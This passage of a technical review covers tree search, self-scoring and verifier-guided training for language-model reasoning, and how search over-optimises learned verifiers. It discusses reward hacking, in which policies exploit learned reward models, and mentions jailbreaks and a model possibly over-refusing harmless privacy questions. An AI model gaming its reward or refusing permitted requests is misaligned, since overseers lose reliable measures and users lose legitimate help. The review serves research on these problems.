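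Supporters of reflection disagree about how large the gap is. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mulberry* that a model often struggles to find its own errors and that other models find them more easily, so they have four models judge each step together.

Xie and colleagues used self-evaluation only to supplement the answer key. The methods below give reflection a larger role, using it to score or rewrite a node in the tree, or to carry a lesson from one branch to another.

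### Labelling steps without any answers

*Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest version of self-scoring, built on an earlier search method called tree of thoughts. The model proposes ten next steps, writes a short justification for each, and labels each step "likely" or "impossible" to help answer the question. "Likely" counts as 10 and "impossible" as 1, and the system averages several ratings for each step. It keeps the best five steps at each depth until the model states a final answer. Every step on the selected path then becomes a preferred step, its discarded siblings become rejected ones, and DPO trains the model on the pairs.

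A step can therefore be the preferred step in a pair even if the model rated its sibling higher, as long as it lies on the selected path. Zhang and colleagues tried rejecting only the lowest-rated sibling, every sibling rated below the preferred step, or every sibling off the path, and the results hardly differed. The individual ratings seem to matter mostly because they determine which paths are kept.

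The table gives average accuracy over seven datasets covering question answering, fact checking and arithmetic.

| Model | Tree search at answer time (%) | Trained to imitate selected paths (%) | Trained on step-wise pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 39.1 | 38.3 | 40.9 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 45.8 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8 | 45.8 | 49.1 |

The trained models write a single trace, yet two of the three beat the search that produced their training data. On average, they also run 57.5 times as fast as the search. On LLaMA2-7B, the search took about 29 minutes per question and the trained model took 38 seconds. Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of up to 4.3% over the untrained models.

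The training pairs used no answer key, so this is the cleanest evidence that self-scoring can improve a policy. But the team helped the method by picking tasks on which tree search already improved these models, and by using performance on a validation set to decide when to stop training.

The paper also adds an argument for step-wise pairs. Two paths from the same tree often share their opening word for word. DPO compares the log-probabilities of the two paths, and the shared opening contributes the same amount to both:

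[log π(opening) + log π(ending⁺ | opening)] − [log π(opening) + log π(ending⁻ | opening)]

If both paths begin "4 × 6 = 24" and then differ, the first term in each bracket cancels, so the model learns nothing about that step from training on whole paths. A step-wise pair compares it with a sibling step, "4 + 6 = 10", so the model learns to prefer it. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that need several facts, shared openings made up 28% of the text. Switching from step-wise pairs to whole paths lowered accuracy there by a relative 4.6%, to below that of plain imitation.

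### Rating answers for helpfulness and safety

*STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies self-scoring to a task where two goals, safety and usefulness, can conflict. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests outright. Users can often get round this training by disguising the request (jailbreaking), and heavy training on refusals tends to make a model less useful. STAIR instead trains the model to reason about a request before deciding whether to help.

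In the initial warm-up, OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote answers to nearly 20,000 prompts, about half harmful requests and half ordinary ones, as a series of titled steps followed by a final answer. The team fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. After that, the model wrote and rated its own training data.

For each prompt, the system runs 200 iterations of MCTS, with four children for each node it expands. Each rollout ends in a final answer. The model rates that answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and labels it safe or unsafe, and the system rescales both ratings to lie between −1 and 1. With H for helpfulness and S for safety, the reward is

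R = S · H + 2S

| Final answer | H | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and helpful | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Unsafe and useless | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Safe but rather unhelpful | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Safe and helpful | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The formula is the same as S · (H + 2). Since H + 2 is always between 1 and 3, R has the same sign as S, so every safe answer gets a higher reward than every unsafe one. Being more helpful raises the reward for a safe answer but lowers it for an unsafe one, because more helpful instructions for doing harm are more dangerous.

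Zhang and colleagues derive the formula from three requirements. Safe answers must come first, and helpfulness must count in favour of safe answers and against unsafe ones. The remaining requirement is that the reward should reduce to an ordinary single-goal reward when one of the ratings is held at a suitable value. Here, S = 1 gives R = H + 2, and H = −1 gives R = S. They prove that if the effect of helpfulness on the reward depends only on S, the last two requirements force the form

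R = F(S) · H + S − C · F(S) + constant

where F is positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones, F equals 1 at the chosen safety value, and C is the chosen helpfulness value. Setting F(S) = S, C = −1 and the constant to zero gives the formula above, which also meets the first requirement.

The formula makes R depend much more on the model's yes-or-no judgement of safety than on its helpfulness rating. If the model misjudges the helpfulness of a safe answer by one point out of five, R changes by 0.5. If it mistakes a safe and helpful answer for an unsafe one, R falls from 3 to −3.

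After the search, the system pairs sibling steps and keeps a pair only if the gap between their values exceeds one threshold and the higher value exceeds another. If the thresholds were 1 and 2, for example, a pair with values 2.5 and 0.5 would pass. A pair at 2.5 and 2.2 would fail because the difference could be noise, and a pair at −1 and −3 would fail because even the better step leads to bad answers. DPO then trains the model on the remaining pairs, with a small imitation term that preserves the step format. The team ran three rounds, each time building new trees with the updated model, and added disguised harmful requests in the second and third.

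The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's scores at each stage of the process. StrongReject measures, from 0 to 1, how well a model resists disguised harmful requests. AlpacaEval gives the share of general questions on which a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4's. InfoFlow tests judgement about private information and reports a correlation, so higher is better.

| Stage | StrongReject | AlpacaEval (%) | GSM8K (%) | InfoFlow |
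|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.41 | 25.6 | 85.6 | 0.42 |
| After the warm-up | 0.65 | 31.2 | 86.1 | 0.79 |
| Round 1 | 0.70 | 34.5 | 86.8 | 0.80 |
| Round 2 | 0.80 | 36.2 | 87.3 | 0.77 |
| Round 3 | 0.88 | 38.7 | 87.6 | 0.74 |

Safety and helpfulness rose together under STAIR, which is unusual. Ordinary DPO on the labelled versions of the data raised StrongReject only to 0.51 and cut AlpacaEval to 15.3%. But about half of STAIR's improvement on StrongReject, and more than two fifths of its improvement on AlpacaEval, came from the warm-up, before the model had rated anything. That part is better evidence for GPT-4o's worked examples than for self-reflection. The rest came from the model's own ratings, and since GPT-4o graded the StrongReject answers, the gain there can't just be the result of the model overrating its own answers.

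Step-wise pairs helped a little. After one round, training on them gave a StrongReject score of 0.696, against 0.666 for the same number of whole-answer pairs from the same trees. Rebuilding the trees helped much more. Using all the prompts in a single round gave 0.734, while spreading them over three rounds gave 0.880. This fits Xie and colleagues' argument for drawing training data from the current policy.

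InfoFlow fell from 0.80 after the first round to 0.74 after the third, which is a warning sign even though the final score is far above the starting one. On a second model, Qwen-2-7B, it dropped from 0.86 to 0.76 in the last round alone. InfoFlow also fell under a rival method, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the model refusing harmless questions about privacy. The same thing may have happened here, since the later rounds added the disguised requests and may have made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. Qwen-2-7B's score on GSM8K also fell slightly, from 87.5% to 85.8%, though most of that loss came in the warm-up.

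Zhang and colleagues also used the trees to train a PRM, which is a value model in the terms used earlier. They took about 70,000 pairs from all three rounds, mostly pairs of partial solutions at the same depth, and trained the PRM to give the better one a higher score. Beam search with this PRM raised the StrongReject score from 0.88 to 0.94, level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5, and both beam search and best-of-N added about three points on AlpacaEval. The PRM learned from values derived from the policy's own ratings, so it may share their errors.

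### Rewriting whole answers

A low score steers the search away from an answer, while a written criticism can also suggest what to change. In *Accessing GPT-4 level Mathematical Olympiad Solutions via Monte Carlo Tree Self-refine*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) build a tree in which every node is a complete answer and every child is a revised version of its parent. The root is either a first attempt or a dummy answer such as "I don't know". At each iteration, the model criticises the selected answer, uses the criticism to rewrite it, and scores the new version from −100 to 100.

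Left to itself, the model gave most answers similar scores, which made them hard to rank. The prompt therefore tells it to grade harshly and never award full marks, and the system subtracts a constant from any score above 95. It also asks for several scores per answer and combines them as

Q(answer) = ½ · (lowest score + average score)

Suppose the model scores a solution to the bakery problem whose final answer is 1, and gives it 60, 40 and 20. The average is 40 and the lowest is 20, so Q, their midpoint, is 30. The rewritten solution's final answer is 15 and it gets 90, 80 and 70, so its Q is 75. The backup phase replaces the parent's value with the average of its own Q and its best child's Q, which here is 52.5. A poor answer that leads to a good revision thus gains value as a starting point for more revisions. The lowest score can only fall as scores accumulate, so the formula also lowers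 the value of answers that the search has graded many times.

Selection also differs from ordinary MCTS, because the search compares all the answers in the tree that can still be revised instead of walking down from the root. An answer stops being a candidate once it has its full quota of children and at least one of them has a higher Q value than it does.

With LLaMA3-8B, accuracy rose steadily with the number of rollouts, each of which produces one revised answer:

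| Benchmark | Single trace (%) | One revision (%) | 4 rollouts (%) | 8 rollouts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.1 | 87.0 | 93.0 | 96.7 |
| MATH | 24.4 | 35.7 | 47.1 | 58.2 |
| AIME (a US school contest) | 2.4 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 11.8 |

An answer key seems to have helped produce these results, which would be striking if the small model had only marked its own work. The paper lists several conditions for ending a search, such as repetitive answers or a limit on rollouts, and none of them requires knowing the correct answer. But according to the instructions for the team's code, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *MCTSr* (2024), the program by default compares answers with the key and stops the search as soon as one is right. Users can switch this off, but the instructions warn that the search will then take a long time. The instructions cover the same six benchmarks as the paper.

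If the published runs used that default, the table is closer to measuring coverage than accuracy. When a search stops at the first right answer, the model doesn't have to pick that answer out from the wrong ones, and can't later replace it with a wrong answer it rates higher. Coverage also rises with more attempts, whether or not the criticism is any good. The paper doesn't compare its method with a majority vote on the same budget, and *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found that rewriting without a tree does worse than a majority vote that uses the same number of tokens.

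The team's next system, *LLaMA-Berry* (2024), keeps the cycle of criticism and rewriting but scores an answer partly by comparing it with its neighbours in the tree. Comparison makes sense if a model can pick the better of two answers but can't score either on a scale from −100 to 100. Its search ends after a fixed number of rollouts. *SANGAM* (2025) adapts the original algorithm to hardware design, using DeepSeek-R1 to write assertions, which are formal statements of how a circuit should behave.

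### Training a model to change course

In the systems above, the search program controls when the model criticises an answer. A model that could notice a wrong step and go back without prompting would not need a search program. Search trees provide training data for this skill because they contain wrong branches alongside right ones.

Liu and colleagues build such training data for Chinese legal exams, where each question has four options. They begin with a good branch and a bad branch from the same tree. They cut the bad branch at a random point and treat everything before the cut as already written, as if the model had gone wrong and not yet noticed. A general language model then writes a passage of reflection that leads from the mistake back to the good branch. In the bakery problem, a pair might look like this:

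- Already written: "4 + 6 = 10."
- Preferred continuation: "Each tray holds 6 rolls, so I should multiply. 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 − 9 = 15."
- Rejected continuation: "10 − 9 = 1."

A reflection pair teaches the model what to do after taking a bad step, whereas an ordinary step-wise pair teaches it to avoid the step. Training data made up only of clean solutions has few examples of such recovery. Training on reflection can also teach a model to recheck its steps endlessly, so Liu and colleagues mix reflection pairs and ordinary pairs in equal numbers.

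The gains were small. Average accuracy over four sets of legal questions rose from 64.80% to 65.84% with a Qwen model and from 45.79% to 46.78% with a LLaMA model. For each method with repeated training, the team reported the best of four rounds, chosen by average accuracy on the test sets, which inflates all of these figures. Preference training did better than an earlier approach that only imitates reflective traces, which scored 64.80% and 44.92%. Prompting alone was less reliable. Asking the untrained Qwen model to revise its answers lowered its average from 59.89% to 55.69%, but raised the LLaMA model's from 31.27% to 38.52%.

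Huang and colleagues use a simpler method for models that handle images as well as text. They take a correct path, choose one of its steps at random, and insert that step's lowest-ranked sibling just before it, followed by a stock sentence saying that the previous step was wrong and needs rethinking. The sentence doesn't explain the mistake, so the model learns to turn back sometimes but gets little help in seeing why. About 15,000 of these traces went into a dataset built from 260,000 questions. Including them raised accuracy on MathVista, a set of maths problems with pictures, from 50.9% to 51.7%.

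Liu and colleagues score finished solutions against the answer key, and Huang and colleagues' search looks for paths that reach the known answer, so neither result shows that a model can do without outside information. The search in *Mulberry* also depends heavily on using four models. It solved 63.8% of a sample of geometry problems with GPT-4o alone and 80.2% with all four. The added models proposed steps as well as judging them, so the comparison can't show whether the gain came from better criticism or more varied ideas.

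### Sharing lessons between branches

In ordinary MCTS, branches share only numbers. If the search finds a mistake in one branch, such as adding trays to rolls, that branch's value falls, but the policy can repeat the mistake in another branch because its prompt doesn't mention it. Written reflections can pass on why the step was wrong as well as its score.

ReST-MCTS already uses a limited form of self-reflection. Before each expansion, Zhang and colleagues prompt the model to review its partial solution and either mark the reasoning as finished or suggest what to try next. The stop signal saves work because the value model alone doesn't reliably detect when a branch has reached a final answer, especially a wrong one. However, the suggestions apply only to the branch under review.

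*PRISM-MCTS* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives all the branches a shared memory with two parts. The system files steps that score above an upper threshold as useful strategies, and steps that score below a lower threshold as known errors. A language model manages the memory, condensing entries and removing duplicates. The policy receives both lists whenever it proposes new steps, anywhere in the tree, so branches can run in parallel and still use one another's results.

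Here the reflection belongs to the system as a whole, because a separate model scores the policy's steps. That model is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in one version and a small trained process reward model (PRM) in the other.

The main benefit is a smaller search. Cheng and colleagues compared their system with MCTS-RAG, a tree search that can also look up documents, and counted the reasoning paths that each explored. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average fell from 18.76 paths to 8.40 with GPT-4.1-mini as the policy. On the 2025 AIME contest, it fell from 6.73 to 2.40 with a Qwen3 model. Accuracy changed little:

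| Policy and method (accuracy, %) | GPQA | Fact checking | MATH500, hardest level | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, MCTS-RAG | 64.65 | 69.50 | 80.60 | 50.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, PRISM-MCTS | 65.08 | 70.50 | 82.09 | 53.33 |
| Qwen3-30B, MCTS-RAG | 63.64 | 70.50 | 94.03 | 66.67 |
| Qwen3-30B, PRISM-MCTS | 65.15 | 68.00 | 93.28 | 63.33 |

PRISM-MCTS scored higher on all four tests with the first policy but lower on three of the four with the second. Its lead and its deficit on AIME are each one problem out of 30. Overall, it seems to reach about the same accuracy with half as many paths or fewer. Compute doesn't fall by the same proportion, because the path count leaves out calls to the scorer and the memory manager, and the lists make every prompt longer.

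Cheng and colleagues also ran the system with the memory switched off, to check whether a narrower search alone could explain the savings. The number of paths stayed at about three, but accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 82% to 77%. Removing only the useful strategies lowered accuracy on that test more than removing only the known errors.

The quality of the scorer also affected how many paths the search explored. With GPT-4.1-mini as the policy, the small PRM and Gemini led to the same accuracy of 70.5%, but the search explored 14.91 paths with the small PRM and 10.60 with Gemini. Shared memory makes scoring errors more harmful. A verifier that gives "4 + 6 = 10" a score of 0.9 wastes effort in one branch of an ordinary tree. With shared memory, that score also puts the step on the list of useful strategies, which the policy is given as advice in every other branch.

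## The case against guiding search with a learned verifier

Critics of verifier-guided search begin with over-optimisation. They argue that search favours answers the verifier overrates, so a more thorough search with a flawed verifier finds more of its errors and can produce worse answers than a less thorough one.

The objection is to learned scores, so it doesn't apply to any search that checks its finished solutions against an answer key. It applies most directly to search at answer time and to methods that train on the model's own ratings.

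### Early evidence

The paper that introduced GSM8K contains an early example of the problem. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a verifier with 6 billion parameters to predict the labels. At test time, the policy wrote many solutions and the verifier picked one. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions up to 400, then started to fall. They attribute the fall to the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier".

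With the verifier's help, the 6-billion-parameter policy still slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters. But a large policy with a small verifier did much better than a small policy with a large verifier, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that the verifier was using coarse heuristics to tell solutions apart.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect over a much wider range. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of one large reward model as the true scores. They used that model to label 100,000 pairs of responses to everyday instructions, then trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on those labels. When they selected responses using one of these other models, the true score rose at first and later fell.

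For best-of-N, the true score followed a simple formula:

R = d · (α − β · d), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Here d² is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the responses from what the policy normally writes. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and β was smaller for larger reward models. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using N up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with N up to 60,000.

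The formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Suppose the peak comes at N = 1,000, where d is about 2.43. At N = 60,000, d is still only 3.16, and the gain in true score is 91% of its maximum. It would take about 50 billion samples to lose the whole gain. So best-of-N usually wastes a lot of computation before it lowers the true score much.

Step-by-step search optimises the verifier's score much more strongly than best-of-N does for the same amount of generated text. Picking the best of four candidates at each of 20 steps takes 80 short samples. By the same formula, each choice adds about 0.64 to the KL divergence, for a total of up to 12.7. Best-of-N would need about 900,000 complete solutions to match that. The comparison is rough, since Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods of optimisation. Still, it suggests why a flaw that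 hardly matters when a verifier ranks a few hundred finished solutions could matter when it ranks every step.

### How a dead end wins

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, work out the mechanism for a single step. The search has V viable candidates and D dead ends, and it keeps only the highest-scoring candidate. Each score is the candidate's true value plus a systematic bias and Gaussian noise, which has standard deviation σ and is independent across candidates. Γ is the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any dead end before the noise is added.

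The proof uses a cutoff. Take the highest noise-free score among the viable candidates and go a further a · σ above it, where a can be any number, including a negative one. The search is sure to pick a dead end if every viable candidate scores below the cutoff and at least one dead end scores above it. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Each viable candidate stays below the cutoff with probability at least Φ(a), and each dead end gets above it with probability at least 1 − Φ(a + Γ/σ). Since the noise is independent,

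P(the search picks a dead end) ≥ Φ(a)^V · [1 − Φ(a + Γ/σ)^D]

This holds for every a, so the a that maximises the right-hand side gives the best guarantee. If the noise is as large as the lead (Γ = σ) and there are one viable candidate and three dead ends, a = −0.3 is a good choice. The viable candidate then falls below the cutoff with probability 0.38, at least one dead end exceeds it with probability 0.56, and the product is about 0.22.

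The table compares this lower bound with the exact probability in the simplest case, where every viable candidate leads every dead end by exactly σ. It also shows how often a random choice would fail.

| Viable candidates | Dead ends | Lower bound on failure | Exact failure rate, simplest case | Failure rate of a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 63 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
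| 16 | 48 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.75 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 4 to 64 roughly doubles the failure rate if only one candidate is viable, but halves it if a quarter are. Widening the search is therefore dangerous mainly when good steps are rare. A weak policy makes failure more likely because fewer viable candidates and more dead ends have a chance of getting a lucky score.

The figures in the third column are lower bounds, so the real failure rate can still be high where the figure is small. In this example the real rate is about twice the bound, or more when the bound is small. The verifier still beats a random choice in every row. The theorem shows that a noisy verifier often loses good steps, but it doesn't show that the search would do better without the verifier.

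### Many steps and wider beams

A search that keeps a single path has to avoid dead ends at every step. If it has a 5% chance of going wrong at each of 20 steps, it stays on a viable path only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To raise that above 90%, the chance of a mistake at each step would have to fall to about 0.5%. So a verifier that looks good on individual steps can be a poor guide to a long solution. Joo and Klabjan also assume that the noise doesn't grow as the solution proceeds, because early steps are the furthest from the answer and the hardest to judge. Under that assumption, the riskiest choices come at the start, where a mistake spoils everything after it.

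Beam search weakens the effect. If the search keeps w candidates, it takes w overrated dead ends to push out the last viable one. The bound keeps the same form, but its second factor becomes the probability that at least w dead ends pass the cutoff. With one viable candidate among 64 and Γ = σ, the bound falls from 0.72 for w = 1 to 0.55 for w = 4 and 0.27 for w = 16.

A search that keeps a quarter of its candidates can still lose its only viable prefix more than a quarter of the time, and if that prefix survives, it has to compete again at the next step. With a budget of 64, each of the 16 survivors gets four continuations, so the viable prefix contributes at most 4 of the next 64 candidates.

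A wider beam on a fixed budget also leaves fewer continuations for each surviving branch. In the limit, each branch gets one continuation and the search becomes best-of-N, with no pruning. Much of a wider beam's protection therefore comes from using the step scores less. MCTS also offers protection because it can return to a neglected branch. Joo and Klabjan accept that such methods can reduce the risk, but argue that any remaining tendency to overrate dead ends still grows with repeated selection.

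### Why random noise is not enough

The extreme-value argument explains why a search with a noisy verifier fails, but it doesn't by itself explain why more search would make the results worse, as it did for Cobbe and colleagues. A wider search finds more viable steps as well as more dead ends.

Suppose that each candidate is viable with probability 1/64, and otherwise keep the simplest case from the table:

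| Candidates | Chance that at least one is viable | Chance that the search picks a viable one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 6% | 3% |
| 64 | 63% | 10% |

The verifier discards most of the good steps that a wider search finds, but the wider search still does better. This holds at any width in the simplest case, where the noise is the same for viable and non-viable candidates and the viable ones score higher on average. A higher score then always means a higher chance of being viable, and widening the search can only raise the winning score.

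Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about whole responses. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent Gaussian noise, and the true scores are also Gaussian. Selecting for a higher learned score then raises the true score and the noise in proportion to their variances, so with equal variances, half of any rise in the learned score is real. With this kind of noise, the true score rises more slowly than the learned score but doesn't fall. They therefore attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained on answers where longer ones are better might keep rewarding length when the extra text no longer helps.

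Another way to get a decline is for the scores of wrong answers to be more spread out than those of right ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With few samples, the group with the higher average tends to win. With many samples, the group with the wider spread wins, because its best scores keep getting further ahead. If right answers have mean μ₊ and standard deviation σ₊, and wrong answers have a lower mean μ₋ and a larger standard deviation σ₋, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

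N* = exp( (μ₊ − μ₋)² / (2 · (σ₋ − σ₊)²) )

The number of samples it takes for wrong answers to catch up depends heavily on the difference in spread. Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.35, they catch up at about 60 samples. At 1.25 it takes about 3,000 samples, and at 1.1 it takes more than 10²¹, so nobody would ever see the decline.

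To see which case is common, Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score a public collection of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often had larger variance. This combination produces a rise in accuracy followed by a fall. Accuracy did fall in some of the settings they tested, but in others it kept improving or levelled off.

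The theory also predicts that much of the benefit of extra samples is lost in selection, even when accuracy never falls. Coverage approaches 100% exponentially as the number of samples N grows, but with Gaussian scores, the gap between best-of-N accuracy and 100% shrinks only roughly as a power of N.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue more generally that as methods such as best-of-N select more strongly, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Quality can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call this theorem the inevitability of reward hacking, but it allows steady improvement, so it doesn't show that selecting harder on an imperfect score always lowers quality eventually.

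The theorem is also too strong as stated, because it is meant to cover any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose a policy's answers are right in the bottom half of the verifier's scores, wrong from the 50th to the 90th percentile, right from the 90th to the 99.9th, and wrong above that. Best-of-N then picks a right answer with probability 0.5^N − 0.9^N + 0.999^N, which is 60% for one sample, 39% for three, 90% for a hundred and 37% for a thousand. Accuracy therefore changes direction twice. The claim does hold for best-of-N if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, which is perhaps the more usual case.

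In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues show that a verifier can be perfect on 95% of responses and still lead a search of about 50 samples to worse responses. They took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and set the learned score equal to the true score except at the top, where higher learned scores went with lower true ones. Even when this affected only the top 5% of responses, a less aggressive selection rule beat best-of-N by 10% from about 50 samples onwards, because 50 random responses have a 92% chance of including at least one from the top 5%. The researchers built this flaw in on purpose, so the experiment can't show how often real verifiers have it.

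### Shared errors and second chances

The assumption of independent noise is the least realistic part of the extreme-value argument. A verifier that overrates "4 + 6 = 10" will probably also overrate "adding 4 and 6 gives 10". Joo and Klabjan say their noise model isn't meant to cover such shared errors, which they treat separately and use to justify a search rule that avoids keeping too many similar candidates.

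Errors shared between candidates make some searches less likely to fail and others more likely. In the earlier example of one viable candidate and 63 dead ends, the dead ends might really be three mistakes, each in 21 wordings that all get the same score. The verifier then has three chances to be badly wrong instead of 63. In the simplest case, where the search keeps one candidate, it fails 45% of the time, compared with 89% when the errors are independent.

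But the beam no longer helps when errors are shared. Keeping 16 candidates reduces the failure rate to about 38% with independent errors, but the rate stays at 45% with shared errors, because any mistake that outscores the viable candidate comes with 21 copies, which fill the whole beam. Real errors presumably fall somewhere in between, so the bounds above can overstate the danger of a narrow search and understate the danger of a wide one.

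The argument also assumes that a wrong step can't be undone. Joo and Klabjan define a viable prefix as one that some correct solution begins with. Taken literally, this makes almost every prefix viable for a model that checks its own work, since a solution can begin with the wrong step "4 + 6 = 10", correct it, and still reach the right answer, 15. A wrong step then makes success less likely but not impossible.

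Suppose again that the search takes a wrong step 5% of the time, but that the model recovers from four out of five of these errors. The chance of an uncorrected error is then 1% per step, and over 20 steps the search loses the answer 18% of the time instead of 64%. The compounding argument is therefore strongest for models that rarely correct themselves, including many of the policies in the tree search papers from 2024. It is weaker for later reasoning models, as long as the verifier doesn't prune a path before the model can repair it.

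### Training on outcome checks alone

The critics' main alternative is to drop the learned verifier and train the policy by reinforcement learning on outcome checks. The best-known example is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It was trained with GRPO on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The policy wrote 16 complete solutions to each question, and fixed rules rewarded it for reaching the right answer and for putting its reasoning in the required format. The training used no search tree, scores for individual steps or learned verifier.

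During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. Its solutions also got longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had trained it on examples of this. The model thus learned some backtracking within a single trace, without a search program and with feedback only on its final answers.

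The team explains that it avoided learned reward models for reasoning, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because it had seen policies learn to exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. The team had tried both PRMs and MCTS early in the project and given them up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which uses the project as a case study, the reasons for dropping PRMs were that

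- it is hard to say what counts as a single step in general reasoning;
- it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct;
- a learned step score leads to reward hacking and needs repeated retraining.

One reason for dropping MCTS was that the value model guiding the search was hard to train. The AlphaZero cycle depends on that model improving.

These reasons deserve some weight, because DeepSeek had a strong incentive to make the methods work and trained at a much larger scale than most of the academic teams. But they come from one company's experience, and its team built trees from tokens, which makes them far deeper than trees built from whole steps. The failure is weak evidence against systems such as rStar-Math, which searched over steps and used an answer key to score every finished solution.

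Supporters of step scores, including Liu and colleagues in their survey of reward models, reply that feedback at the end of a solution is too sparse to improve the steps in between. It is sparsest on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 85% of groups, and every attempt in those groups gets the same accuracy reward.

The same survey concedes that outcome rewards can beat PRMs in reinforcement learning, where PRMs may suffer from severe reward hacking. It finds PRMs more useful for choosing among solutions at answer time, if the step scores are reliable. This narrows the disagreement, because a learned step score may still be useful for guiding a short search even though it is probably a bad target for long training.

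Tree search can also assign credit to individual steps without a learned verifier. *DeepSearch* does this by passing the results of outcome checks back up its tree. It can choose the next node to expand from anywhere on the edge of the tree, without starting at the root each time. The method addresses the complaint about sparse feedback and avoids most of the danger that the critics describe, but it takes more computation and still needs problems with known answers.

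That last requirement also limits the critics' alternative. R1-Zero scored only 24.7% on the general questions in AlpacaEval, while the full DeepSeek-R1 model scored 87.6%. The full model's training added fine-tuning on other kinds of data and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, which no rule could check. The team used these learned rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

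## The case for repairing the verifier or the search rule

An imperfect verifier can still be worth using. In the extreme-value examples above, the noisy verifier beat a random choice every time. Researchers who take this view try to keep the information in the scores and limit the damage from the errors. Some change the search rule so that one kind of mistake can't fill the whole search. Others train the verifier on cleaner labels or on mistakes that are harder to detect. Where code, direct tests or a formal proof can settle a question, these researchers prefer those methods to a learned score.

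### Keeping varied candidates

Joo and Klabjan follow their analysis of over-optimisation with a remedy called maximin search. It leaves the policy and the PRM as they are, and changes only which partial solutions survive each round. Ordinary beam search keeps the m candidates with the highest scores. Maximin search keeps the set of m candidates with the highest value of

total score − B · √(qᵀKq)

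Here q is a list with a 1 for each candidate in the set and a 0 for each of the others. K is a table of similarities between candidates, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, which the search measures by comparing the PRM's internal representations of them. The product qᵀKq adds up the similarities within the set, counting each pair of candidates twice and each candidate's similarity to itself once. B is how large the verifier's errors might be.

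Suppose there is room for two candidates and B = 0.5.

- Two near-duplicates score 0.90 and 0.88, with a similarity of 0.95. Then qᵀKq is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.95 = 3.9, the penalty is 0.5 × √3.9 = 0.99, and the total is 1.78 − 0.99 = 0.79.
- The first of these and a different candidate score 0.90 and 0.80, with a similarity of 0.1. Then qᵀKq is 2.2, the penalty is 0.74, and the total is 1.70 − 0.74 = 0.96.

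Beam search would keep the near-duplicates. Maximin search keeps the varied pair.

The penalty follows from assuming that the verifier makes similar errors on similar candidates and that B limits the overall size of those errors. Joo and Klabjan prove that B · √(qᵀKq) is then exactly the largest total error that a set can have. This maximum is 2B for two identical candidates, because any error counts twice, and about 1.41B for two unrelated ones. Subtracting it from the set's total score gives the lowest true total consistent with the scores, and the search picks the set for which this minimum is highest.

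This is aimed at the case where a wider beam helps least, when many wordings of one mistake share a high score and take all the places. Joo and Klabjan prove that a beam of dead ends no longer has the highest penalised total if the dead ends resemble one another more than they resemble the best viable prefix, and that prefix scores only slightly lower. With two places, B = 0.5 and the similarities above, "slightly" means within about 0.21 of the weaker dead end. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the viable prefix gets in, because a more varied set of dead ends might have a higher total.

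The worst-case guarantee holds only if B actually bounds the verifier's errors, and checking this requires true scores for the steps. Without them, Joo and Klabjan estimate B from how much the PRM's scores vary within a trace. A verifier that is confidently and consistently wrong would produce a low estimate of B, and so a small penalty when a large one is needed.

They tested the method with one PRM and two small policies. The table gives accuracy at the larger of two budgets, which was 64 candidates at a time.

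| Policy and method (accuracy, %) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
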